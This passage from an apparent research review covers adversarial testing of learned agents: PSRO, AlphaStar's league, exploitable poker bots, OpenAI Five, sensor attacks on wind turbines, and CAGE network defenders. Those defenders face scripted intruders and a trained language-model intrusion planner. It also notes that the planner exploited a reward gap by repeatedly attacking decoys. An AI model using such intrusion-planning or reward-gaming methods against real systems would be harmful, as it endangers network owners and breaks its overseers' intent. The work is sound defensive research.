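Learning weakens the guarantee in several ways. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), PSRO with the equilibrium mix still converges in finite games if it runs for enough rounds and training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. But this can take far more rounds than is practical, and the survey cites a proof that double oracle can need exponentially many in games with several moves, such as poker.

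A learner may also miss an improvement that exists. The algorithm then appears to have converged, when the learner has only failed to find an attack. Some researchers call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that the learner could not find a way to beat it with the available computing power. Any failed attack has the same limitation, since a stronger attack might still succeed.

The guarantee applies to the whole mix of policies, so it no longer holds if a developer deploys only the newest one. In laser tag, using only the newest policy raised the loss on the smallest map from 5.5% to 14.7%, though it slightly lowered the loss on the largest.

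Lanctot and colleagues saw this effect in Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Their method, PSRO, improved quickly and then levelled off. A competing method based on fictitious play, which learns an average of its own past strategies, ended up less exploitable, but PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents. A developer who tested only against those opponents would have picked the more exploitable program.

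Work on the method continues in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) addresses the amount of play the method needs. Researchers have also applied double oracle to simulated computer networks and trained a detector against a ranked population of evaders.

### The AlphaStar league

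The best-known training population belongs to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that each sees only in part. Many strategies form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so an agent that trains by playing itself can keep switching between them without improving. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a "league" of agents with different roles, all of which began by imitating human games, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

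The main agents are the ones the developers wanted to deploy. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen copies of past league members, choosing difficult opponents more often. The chance that agent $A$ meets frozen opponent $B$ is proportional to

$$\bigl(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\bigr)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With $p = 1$, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time plays them in 7%, 33% and 60% of these games. Equal shares would waste games on opponents it already beats, and could let it ignore a rare but devastating counter-strategy.

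Main exploiters train against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. If they win too rarely to learn, they practise against earlier versions of those agents. Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, the league stores a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting version, which was trained to imitate humans, so that it can look for a different weakness. League exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole league in a similar way. Neither type has to be a good all-round player.

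Twelve agents trained for 44 days and left almost 900 stored players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

To test which parts of the league mattered, the researchers ran smaller experiments with one map and one match-up. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents, using the Elo scale from chess. In a league of only main agents, the rating reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A second measure, which compares whole leagues when each uses its best mix of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62% with the same additions.

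Another experiment left out the exploiters and compared rules for choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as self-play combined with games against hard past opponents. But the pure self-play agent had forgotten a good deal that the rating didn't reflect. Its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the combination.

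This is good evidence that exploiters and stored opponents reduce novelty loss. The main agents also improved over time against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of training, such as an early rush. The evidence on adaptation is weaker. Main exploiters became less successful during training, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit, but could also mean that the exploiters were missing weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses because they trained towards specified goals.

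The games against humans don't settle the question either, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues say that this did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. They stopped one set of games early because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised.

How well a league works also depends on its size. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller copy with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but the league as a whole remained quite limited in variety and strength.

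### Poker programs that do worse than folding

A program can do well against every opponent in a strong pool and still have a severe weakness. Lisý and Bowling (2016) demonstrated this in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, using programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players may bet any number of chips. The full game is far too large to solve, so the programs' developers solved a simplified version that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes.

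Lisý and Bowling's test, local best response, needs no training. It starts by treating all of the opponent's possible two-card hands as equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, it asks how likely the program was to take action $a$ in situation $s$ with each hand $h$, written $\sigma(s,h,a)$, and updates the probability of that hand:

$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}.$$

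If the program always raises with two aces but raises only one time in ten with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the weak hand. The attacker then estimates its chance $w$ of winning and picks the action with the highest expected gain, on the simple assumption that nobody bets again. Calling a bet that costs $c$ chips, for example, is worth

$$w \times \text{pot} - (1-w)\,c.$$

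The usual unit for poker results is a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 units on average, because the forced bets cost 1,000 and 500 on alternate hands. Fewer than 24 units separated the top three programs in their matches at the 2016 competition.

| Player | Loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 |
| Act1 (third in 2016) | 3,302 |
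| Slumbot (second in 2016) | 4,020 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |

Each program's loss is its highest across all versions of the test, and all are more than four times the loss from folding every hand. The attack won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. The competition's winner was not tested because its developers could not support the test in time.

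Always folding is not a better way to play, since it loses 750 units to every opponent. The programs lose thousands only to an opponent who knows how they would play every hand, which an opponent at the table cannot see. But their narrow margins in the competition did not reveal this weakness.

The true worst-case loss may be even higher. Lisý and Bowling also attacked a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 units per hand when it kept to the same bet sizes, although an exact best response within those limits would have won 90. When it could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 units per hand. Testing with only the first attacker would have made the program look very robust.

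### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five, which plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2, faced a much larger pool of people. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0.

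*More on Dota 2* describes how OpenAI let visitors to a 2017 event play over 1,000 games against a one-against-one bot that preceded OpenAI Five, and try to beat it by any means. The visitors found three kinds of exploit, including luring dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around. Two years later, OpenAI said it didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was, and opened it to the public for four days to find out.

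OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, often because they were losing, its win rate was 99.0%. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games. A few others won two or three in a row. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that players had catalogued the bot's weaknesses but found no exploits that were easy to carry out.

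This was a harder test than AlphaStar's, because people knew what they were playing and could try again. The result is good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness as easy to exploit as the 2017 bot's. But 99.4% is an average over 3,193 teams, most of which never won, whereas exploitability depends on the best attacker. The team with ten wins may have found a repeatable method or may just have been very good. Its win rate would help distinguish the two, but the reports don't include its number of losses.

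A second program, Rerun, did far better against OpenAI Five than any of these teams, winning over 98% of games. Berner and colleagues trained it from scratch with the final version of their training system, which took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun was probably just a stronger player, since its training was not aimed at OpenAI Five's weaknesses. Even so, OpenAI Five, which had won 99.4% of its games against the public, lost almost every game to an opponent outside that pool.

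### Attacks on wind-farm sensors

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing opponents outside games. It simulates two wind turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past the second and increase their total output. A controller learned to do this from sensor readings, while an adversary learned to falsify the readings within fixed limits. The scripted alternative to the learned adversary was random noise plus a constant error in each episode.

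The researchers tried three forms of co-training. In the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the second method, each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and the scripted noise. In self-play, the controller and adversary learned at the same time.

The arms race caused some controllers to lose earlier skills. One could no longer cope with scripted noise and another no longer worked properly with accurate sensors, though later controllers partly recovered. The Go defenders, which kept their old training games, avoided this problem. The controllers that trained against all earlier adversaries did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round.

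Adversaries trained by self-play did the most damage on average, both to controllers trained by the same method as the adversary and to a standard controller that calculates its settings from a physical model. But the controllers trained by self-play performed badly because the adversary came to dominate them.

Yet when Quick and colleagues played the best controller and adversary from each method against each other, the arms-race controller was the most robust. In its worst match, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that didn't steer, while the controller trained on scripted noise produced 39% less. The most damaging adversary in this comparison also came from the arms race.

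The result favours learned adversaries over scripted noise, but it doesn't show that forgetting is harmless or that an arms race is the best way to train. The controller's worst match was the worst among only a few selected adversaries, and the researchers did not train a new adversary against the controller for this comparison. They also warn that results varied widely with the random seed and that other training runs would almost certainly turn out differently.

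## Network defenders tested against a second scripted intruder

Programs that guard computer networks usually train against scripted intruders. The widely used simulation CAGE 2 has two that attack, so researchers can measure novelty loss by training a defender against one and testing it against the other. None of the intruders in this section adapts to the defender, so these experiments can't measure adaptation loss.

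### The CAGE 2 simulation

CAGE 2 began as a competition, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge. Its organisers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), describe it in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The network belongs to a factory and has 13 machines in three sections, called subnets. The user subnet has five ordinary computers, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has three computers and the server the factory depends on.

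The intruder starts with full control of one user computer, and the defender can't remove it from there. To take over another machine, the intruder has to find it, scan it for services, exploit one to gain limited access, and raise that to full control. Once it fully controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

At each step, the defender sees signs of scanning or attack on each machine and an estimate of the intruder's access. Monitoring misses about one exploit in 20, and simulated employees cause false alarms. The defender then chooses one of 145 actions. It can analyse a machine more closely, remove an intruder that has only limited access, restore a machine to a clean state, or set up a decoy (a fake service). Setting up a decoy takes the defender one step and usually delays the intruder by at least two.

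The defender's score for each step is

$$R = -0.1h - s - r - 10d,$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary computers the intruder fully controls (not counting the one it started on) and $s$ is the number of servers. The last two terms are penalties for actions in that step: $r$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine, which interrupts people's work, and $d$ is 1 if the intruder disrupted the operational server. The scores add up over a game of 30, 50 or 100 steps, and a perfect total is zero.

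There are two attacking scripts. B-line is given the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving on to the next. A third script does nothing, to test whether the defender overreacts. Almost all the competition's entries scored zero against it, the best possible score.

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) report that a defender that does nothing for 100 steps scores −1,134 against B-line and −972 against Meander. The competition's winner scored about −14 and −17.

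### Swapping the intruders

McFadden and colleagues trained one defender on B-line, one on Meander and one on both, then tested each against both intruders. The table gives the defenders' average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Trained on | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
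| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Both | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

They used MiniCAGE, a simplified and much faster version of the simulation, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the competition. *CybORG++* (2024) lists the simplifications, which include a single decoy action per machine instead of a choice of decoys.

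The B-line specialist's novelty loss is 85 points, while the Meander specialist's is only 18. The Meander specialist's two confidence intervals overlap, so its loss may not be real. This smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean that training on Meander produces a more general defender.

But Meander is the harder opponent. The defender trained on it scores 42 points less against it than the B-line specialist scores against B-line. It is fairer to compare the two defenders against the same intruder. Against Meander, the B-line specialist scores 43 points less than the Meander specialist. Against B-line, the Meander specialist scores 60 points less than the B-line specialist. The Meander specialist's drop in score when it switches to B-line looks small because B-line is easier, not because its skill transferred well.

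An earlier swap is less affected by this problem. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) used the first CAGE challenge, which had the same network structure and the same two intruders. Its specialists scored −10.80 against B-line and −7.06 against Meander, so the two intruders were about equally difficult for a defender trained on them. After the swap, the B-line specialist's score fell to −61.05 and the Meander specialist's to −38.52. Little of these novelty losses of 50 and 31 points can come from a difference in difficulty.

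However, not every defender fails this test. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) built a defender that receives the network as a graph of machines and connections, whereas most others receive a fixed list of numbers. It scored −15.93 against B-line after training only on Meander, and −20.76 against Meander after training only on B-line. Ordinary specialists in the same study, tested against the intruders they had trained on, scored −13.23 against B-line and −16.28 against Meander. The graph-based defender therefore came within five points of the specialists against intruders it hadn't trained on. Its novelty loss is unknown because the paper doesn't give its scores against the intruders it did train on, but the loss can't be large unless those scores were close to perfect.

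That last condition matters less than it might seem, because even a perfect score of zero would make the losses only 16 and 21 points.

### Training on both intruders

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on both intruders mitigates the problem, because the resulting defender does better than the specialists on the mixture and against the intruder each specialist hadn't trained on. The evidence for an advantage on the mixture is very weak. The defender trained on both scored −60.2 and the B-line specialist −61.4, and the specialist's confidence interval contains the other defender's entire interval.

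The defender trained against both intruders beat each specialist on the opponent that specialist hadn't trained against. It beat the Meander specialist by 39 points against B-line, and the B-line specialist by 25 points against Meander. Since this defender had trained against both intruders, the results show that training against an opponent helps, but they don't show how it would perform against a third script.

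Training on both also had a cost. The resulting defender did 21 points worse against B-line than the B-line specialist and 18 points worse against Meander than the Meander specialist, though in the second case the intervals overlap slightly. If a fraction $x$ of intrusions follow B-line and the rest follow Meander, its expected score is

$$-40.2x - 79.2(1-x).$$

If we do the same calculation for the specialists and take the averages at face value, the defender trained on both scripts is the best of the three only when B-line makes up about 32% to 54% of intrusions. The Meander specialist is better below that range, and the B-line specialist is better above it. If the intruder could choose the script, the defender trained on both and the Meander specialist would do about equally well, with worst scores of −79.2 and −79.0.

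Kiely and colleagues describe the same trade-off among the competition's entries, in which a single network trained on every intruder can handle all of them but does worse against each than a network trained on that intruder alone. But King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a defender trained on both intruders did slightly better against Meander than one trained only on Meander.

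Another solution is to keep the specialists and train a controller to choose which one acts at each step. Foley and colleagues won the first CAGE challenge this way. Their combined defender scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander, about as well as the right specialist for each. Choosing a specialist at random gave −41.68 and −33.52, so nearly all the benefit depends on the controller choosing well. Hierarchical defenders like this one also did best overall in CAGE 2.

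### Weaker intruders that do more damage

When a defender trains against B-line and is tested against Meander, or the reverse, it is hard to tell whether a drop in performance comes from the opponent's novelty or its difficulty. Two groups avoided this problem by making a familiar intruder less efficient. If a defender does worse against the modified intruder, a more skilled opponent can't be the reason.

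Wolk and colleagues had entered six learned defenders in CAGE 2, the best of which came second. All six had trained on both intruders, in various proportions. The researchers then modified Meander, which normally never attacks a machine it has already exploited, even if the defender has since removed it. The new version, RandomMeander, attacks any machine it has discovered. It wastes many turns on machines it already controls, but it can also retake those it has lost.

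| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 | +178.4 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 | +138.3 |
| Restores by a fixed rule | −192.62 | −175.22 | +17.4 |
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 | −7.4 |
| Ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 | −6.5 |
| Transfer Learning | −18.24 | −24.68 | −6.4 |
| TL + Embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 | −2.6 |
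| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 | −14.7 |
| HPPO | −57.89 | −42.08 | +15.8 |

The three untrained defenders all did better against RandomMeander, which confirms that it is the weaker attacker. Five of the six learned defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%, but these losses were only 3 to 15 points, and every learned defender still did far better than the untrained ones. The sixth, HPPO, improved by 27% but was still the worst of the six. Wolk and colleagues suggest that HPPO had adapted less closely to the details of each script, which would also explain why it did poorly against the original Meander.

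King and colleagues weakened the intruders more simply, by giving B-line and Meander a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step. These "sleepy" versions otherwise behave as before. King and colleagues likened the change to a defender training against automated attacks and then facing a slower, human attacker.

They tested the hierarchical defender from Cardiff University that had won CAGE 2. In the worst case, its score fell by 1,982%. If that fall was from its usual 100-step score of −16.60 against Meander, the new score would be about −346, a far greater loss than any in Wolk and colleagues' experiment. When Meander ran at half speed, the defender failed to recognise it and chose the specialist trained on B-line instead of the one it had for Meander.

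King and colleagues' own defender, which uses a graph of the network, scored 50% better against the sleepy B-line and about the same or slightly better against the sleepy Meander. The graph may explain the difference, as they argue, but so may the lack of a controller that could choose the wrong specialist. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, and also testing a defender with neither a graph nor a controller would have helped.

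When the researchers shuffled the order in which this defender received the machines, its total score over the competition's games fell from −57 to −1,951, almost as bad as acting at random. The scores of two other versions of their design, which don't depend on the order, changed by less than 2%, but King and colleagues didn't report testing those versions against the sleepy intruders.

### Learning the script's timing and route

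A defender that trains for thousands of games against the same script can learn when the intruder will act and where it will go next, so it can prepare for an attack before seeing one. But a small change to the script can make those preparations useless.

McFadden and colleagues showed how much timing can matter by changing only who moves first in each step. A defender that trained moving first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the intruder moved first. A defender trained with the intruder moving first lost much less when the order was reversed, dropping from −15.8 to −21.0. When the order varied at random, a defender trained on both orders scored −24.6, worse than the −18.3 of the defender trained only with the intruder moving first, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

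In an experiment on the network's layout, Wolk and colleagues added connections so that four user computers each led to both of two enterprise servers instead of only one. B-line then had several short routes and chose between them at random. Over 100 steps, Multi-Ensemble's score against B-line fell from −11.5 to −19.4. Its score against Meander hardly changed, because Meander takes over all the user computers before moving on and gains nothing from the extra routes.

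Kiely and colleagues found that the competition's second-placed defender also varied its decoys depending on the attacker. It relied heavily on one type of decoy against B-line, which keeps attempting the same attack. It used a broader range of decoys and restored machines more often against Meander, which attacks more widely.

If an intruder is predictable enough, knowing its script may help a defender more than having perfect information about the network. Wolk and colleagues trained a defender that had perfect information and always knew which intruder it faced. Against B-line, it scored −14.9 over 100 steps, worse than the −11.5 that Multi-Ensemble scored with noisy information. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the defender with perfect information was a simpler model with mostly default settings.

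The same explanation fits the defenders' trouble with RandomMeander. Against Meander, a machine that the defender has cleaned stays clean, so there is little reason to keep guarding it. Wolk and colleagues think their defenders struggled partly because they had never seen an intruder return to a cleaned machine. The researchers also suspect that some untested strategy would do more damage than RandomMeander, but they didn't train an attacker to look for one.

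### How often researchers assume a fixed attacker

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security. They judged that 23 did nothing to address changing conditions in the task and 13 addressed them only partly. The remaining 30 either handled them adequately or studied a task without any. Researchers most often failed to account for changes in the behaviour of others in the simulation, for example by assuming a fixed attacker.

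These figures don't show what share of network defenders train against scripts, because only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence and many of the others trained attackers. The review also left out research in which several agents learn together, where most co-training of attackers and defenders would appear. In CAGE 2, at least, the original scripts are still the usual starting point. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) begins with defenders trained against B-line and Meander, then gives the intruder new abilities.

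## Network defenders tested against learned and language-model attackers

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, ran fresh-attacker tests on five network defenders. They froze each defender and trained a language model to plan intrusions against it. All five scored far worse than against their usual scripted attackers, but the attacker's adaptation may explain little of the drop for one of them. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, later did almost as much damage to that defender with a fixed script they wrote by hand.

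Both groups worked in simulation. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that was trained with reinforcement learning to respond to intruders.

### CAGE 4 and CyberWheel

CAGE 4 comes from the same series of competitions as CAGE 2, but five agents defend the network instead of one. The network belongs to a military organisation and includes a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, which nobody defends and where the intruder starts. Each subnet has 3 to 10 workstations and 1 to 6 servers, and these numbers and the machines' weaknesses change from game to game.

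A game lasts 500 steps. The team loses points when simulated employees can't do their work or reach a service, and when the intruder completes certain disruptive actions. A perfect score is zero, and a team that does nothing scores −6,593 against the standard intruder.

That intruder is a script. It tracks the stage it has reached on each machine it has found, and draws its next action from a table of probabilities for that stage. Its moves vary from game to game, but the probabilities are the same whichever defender it faces.

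CyberWheel is a separate simulation that can model very large networks, though Masukawa and colleagues used a network of 15 machines. The defender relies on decoys and earns points when the intruder attacks them, so a good score is positive. The standard intruder works through the servers in the order it found them and easily falls for decoys.

### A language model that plans intrusions

The attacker in *TRIDENT* combines three language models. The first summarizes the records of earlier intrusions. The second, the planner, uses the summary to propose a strategy. The third turns the strategy into a program that carries out a whole intrusion without further help. Only the planner learns, and it is small for a language model, with 7 billion parameters.

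For each summary, the planner writes eight strategies. The resulting programs each play a full game against the frozen defender and receive a reward $r_i$, which counts their successes and subtracts points for failures. Training then compares each strategy with the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

Strategies with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The researchers trained a separate planner for each defender.

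On CAGE 4, the planner could only adjust the standard script, mainly by changing which machines the script prioritized and how often it took each action. The planner couldn't add new kinds of attack, so all the extra damage came from using the existing ones differently.

The planner was trained to maximize its own reward rather than to lower the defender's score directly. This made little difference on CAGE 4, where the two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.87 to −0.94). The reward needed more careful design on CyberWheel. When the researchers removed a penalty for attacking decoys, the planner learned to attack them repeatedly, which raised both its own reward and the defender's score.

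Four of the defenders play CAGE 4. KEEP is a graph-based defender from King and colleagues, whose similar design for CAGE 2 coped well with slowed-down intruders. Two versions of H-MARL divide the work into sub-tasks and use a higher-level policy to choose between them. MARL is a simpler team in which each agent learns only from its own observations. The table gives the defenders' average scores, and its last column gives the average percentage by which the four CAGE 4 scores worsened.

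| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Second H-MARL | MARL | CyberWheel defender | Average loss on CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 | – |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 | 49% |
| Untrained planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 | 183% |
| Untrained planner, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 | 52% |
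| Ordinary learned attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 | 36% |
| Trained planner | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 | 628% |

The trained planner made the CAGE 4 scores worse by between 138% and 930%, and cut the CyberWheel defender's reward by 99%. These percentages depend heavily on how well each defender scored against the scripted attacker. The second H-MARL has the smallest percentage loss because its score against the script was already bad, but it lost 1,301 points, while H-MARL Expert lost 717.

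None of the CAGE 4 defenders became useless. Their lowest score, −2,242, was far above the −6,593 that an inactive team scored against only the standard script. The inactive team would presumably have done even worse against a trained planner.

Each CAGE 4 attack planner trained for 1.2 million simulated steps, about 0.5% as many as KEEP. Masukawa and colleagues report that KEEP trained for 500,000 games of 500 steps, or 250 million steps. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to run three language models and the planner's earlier training on text.

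### What the weaker attackers show

The untrained language models did much less damage than the trained planner, even though the comparison favoured them by leaving games in which the program crashed out of their averages but not out of the trained planner's. GPT-4o did less damage to every CAGE 4 defender than the untrained 7-billion-parameter planner did, which Masukawa and colleagues attribute to having developed their prompts around the smaller model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what a current model could do without training.

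The ordinary learned attacker was a small neural network that used no language model and chose one action at a time. It was trained by reinforcement learning against the same frozen defenders. It trained for 4 million steps, more than three times as many as the planner had on CAGE 4, yet it made the defenders' CAGE 4 scores only 36% worse on average.

The defender scored −315 against the second H-MARL and −941 against the standard script. The learned attacker did 626 points less damage than the script, so it fell at least that far short of the most damage possible. If the researchers had tested with this attacker alone, the defender would have appeared to become safer when its opponent adapted.

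In CyberWheel, the same kind of attacker reduced the defender's score to −66, slightly lower than its score of 36 against the planner. An adaptive attacker could therefore defeat that defender with or without a language model. The planner learned to abandon machines that looked like decoys, and once decoys stopped working, the defender had few other ways to earn points.

The planner also missed attacks, although its three runs against H-MARL Expert ended so close together (−843, −856 and −850) that they suggested the defender's score could go no lower. In a side experiment, Masukawa and colleagues switched off the step that repairs faulty programs. Two of those runs ended at −646 and −741, and the third reached −1,358. They rightly treat the third run as a sign of unstable training, but it also shows that H-MARL Expert can do at least 500 points worse than in the main result.

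Comparing the untrained and trained planners gives a first estimate of how much of each defender's loss came from adaptation. If the untrained planner counts as an unseen script, the further drop under the trained planner makes up 84% of KEEP's total loss and 83% of MARL's, but only 35% of H-MARL Expert's and 42% of the second H-MARL's.

These shares are probably too high. Training against one defender also makes a planner better at intrusion in general, and some of that skill would work against any defender. Playing each trained planner against the defenders it hadn't trained on would separate this general skill from what it learned about its own target, as the grid of matches did in Go. Masukawa and colleagues had the planners for this test but report only the matches between each planner and its own target.

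### A harsher script written by hand

Rice and colleagues instead used a scripted intruder, Wrecker, that had not trained against any defender. It has the same stages and actions as the standard script, but it takes full control of machines sooner, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends more of its time on actions that lower the defenders' score. The researchers chose its settings by hand, without a search or a language model, and wrote it in the format that the planner in *TRIDENT* uses.

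| Defender | Standard script | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points to Wrecker as to the standard script. For H-MARL Expert, the result almost matches the trained planner's −850. A fall of this size against a trained attacker therefore doesn't by itself show that the attacker found a weakness specific to its target. The run that reached −1,358 suggests that an adaptive attacker could find more, but in most runs it didn't.

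The planner may well have learned something similar to Wrecker. In the example strategy that Masukawa and colleagues publish from CAGE 4, the planner explores less and concentrates on machines it already partly controls. This harsher goal would probably hurt most defenders trained against the standard script.

Wrecker is unfamiliar to the defenders, and it does more harm than the standard script with each machine it takes. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight other unseen scripts, all variants of the standard one that Masukawa and colleagues had used to collect training data. KEEP scored between −99 and −206, and it did better against seven of the eight than against the script it had trained on. Its average was −129, a gain of 58 points, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't lower KEEP's score by 900 points.

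Harshness explains much more of the loss. The researchers built a series of scripts between the standard one and Wrecker. KEEP scored −317 against a script that took control as quickly as Wrecker but chose its machines at random. As the researchers made the script more likely to choose machines it already fully controlled, KEEP's score fell to −325, −539, −773 and −928, and finally to −1,116, its score against Wrecker.

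Further training against Wrecker recovered little of KEEP's 928-point loss, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, which improved its score by 72, 109 and 26 points on average. Against a milder version of Wrecker, one of three such runs helped and the other two made KEEP worse. Longer training or a different method might do better, so these runs don't prove that the rest of the loss was unavoidable.

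A simple rule that sees the true state of the whole network and restores any machine the intruder controls scored −275 against Wrecker. This suggests that a defender can contain this intruder if it knows where the intruder is. KEEP has to work from incomplete and sometimes false alarms, and no experiment here shows how well a defender could do with only that information.

### Why the two sets of results don't subtract

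KEEP scored −1,116 against Wrecker and −2,084 against the trained planner, but the 968-point difference may not be a reliable measure of the adaptation loss. One reason is that the two scores came from different versions of KEEP. Rice and colleagues used the released version, while Masukawa and colleagues retrained theirs from the published code. The two versions scored about the same against the standard script, but they may still have different weaknesses.

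Retraining can change KEEP's performance substantially. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the training program, then trained KEEP from scratch three times. The three copies scored −317, −219 and −190 against the standard script, compared with −191 for the released version. They also found that the copy of KEEP stored with the code for *TRIDENT* has a larger network than the paper describes and different training settings, though it isn't clear whether that copy produced the published scores.

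Even if the defenders were identical, the answer would depend on which script is used, as it did for the border inspector. With Wrecker as the unseen script, KEEP has a novelty loss of 928 points and an adaptation loss of about 970. With the eight milder scripts, it has a novelty gain of 58 points and an adaptation loss of about 1,950.

The comparison for H-MARL Expert is more reliable, because both groups say they used the released version and they got similar scores against the standard script. Subtraction gives an adaptation loss of 7 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

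### Chance and hidden charges in the scores

KEEP chooses each action at random, with higher-rated actions more likely. The competition's evaluation program fixes the random numbers used to generate the network but not those used to choose KEEP's actions, so running the same test twice gives different scores.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect of random draws by repeating the same 100 games with different draws. Against the standard script, the draws accounted for 89% of the variation in KEEP's single-game score, and differences between networks accounted for the rest. An average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6 points against the standard script and 32 against Wrecker. Two tests of the same KEEP against Wrecker differed by as much as 89 points.

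A fall of 900 points is far too large to be noise. But the top two entries in the CAGE 4 competition were less than 5 points apart, and if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, 100 games are too few to tell which was better. Published tables also differ in what they report after the ± sign. Masukawa and colleagues give the spread between the averages of three runs, which was 1.4 points for KEEP, while other papers give the much larger spread between single games.

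Sampling its actions also helps KEEP. When Rice and colleagues made it always take its highest-rated action instead, its score against the standard script fell from −187 to −552. If a paper doesn't report which mode it used, its scores could be off by a factor of about three.

The team loses a point each time a defender orders an agent to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the competition's tables of rewards and penalties. KEEP gives about 77 such orders per game, which account for 41% of the points it loses against the standard script. H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 51 points, 40 of them because it gives fewer of these orders.

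Against Wrecker, the same charge is 7% of KEEP's loss and 5% of H-MARL's. Without it, KEEP's loss against Wrecker would be about 9.5 times its loss against the standard script, and H-MARL's would be about 8 times. The hidden charge therefore makes the percentage fall look smaller, and the percentages in *TRIDENT* have the same problem.

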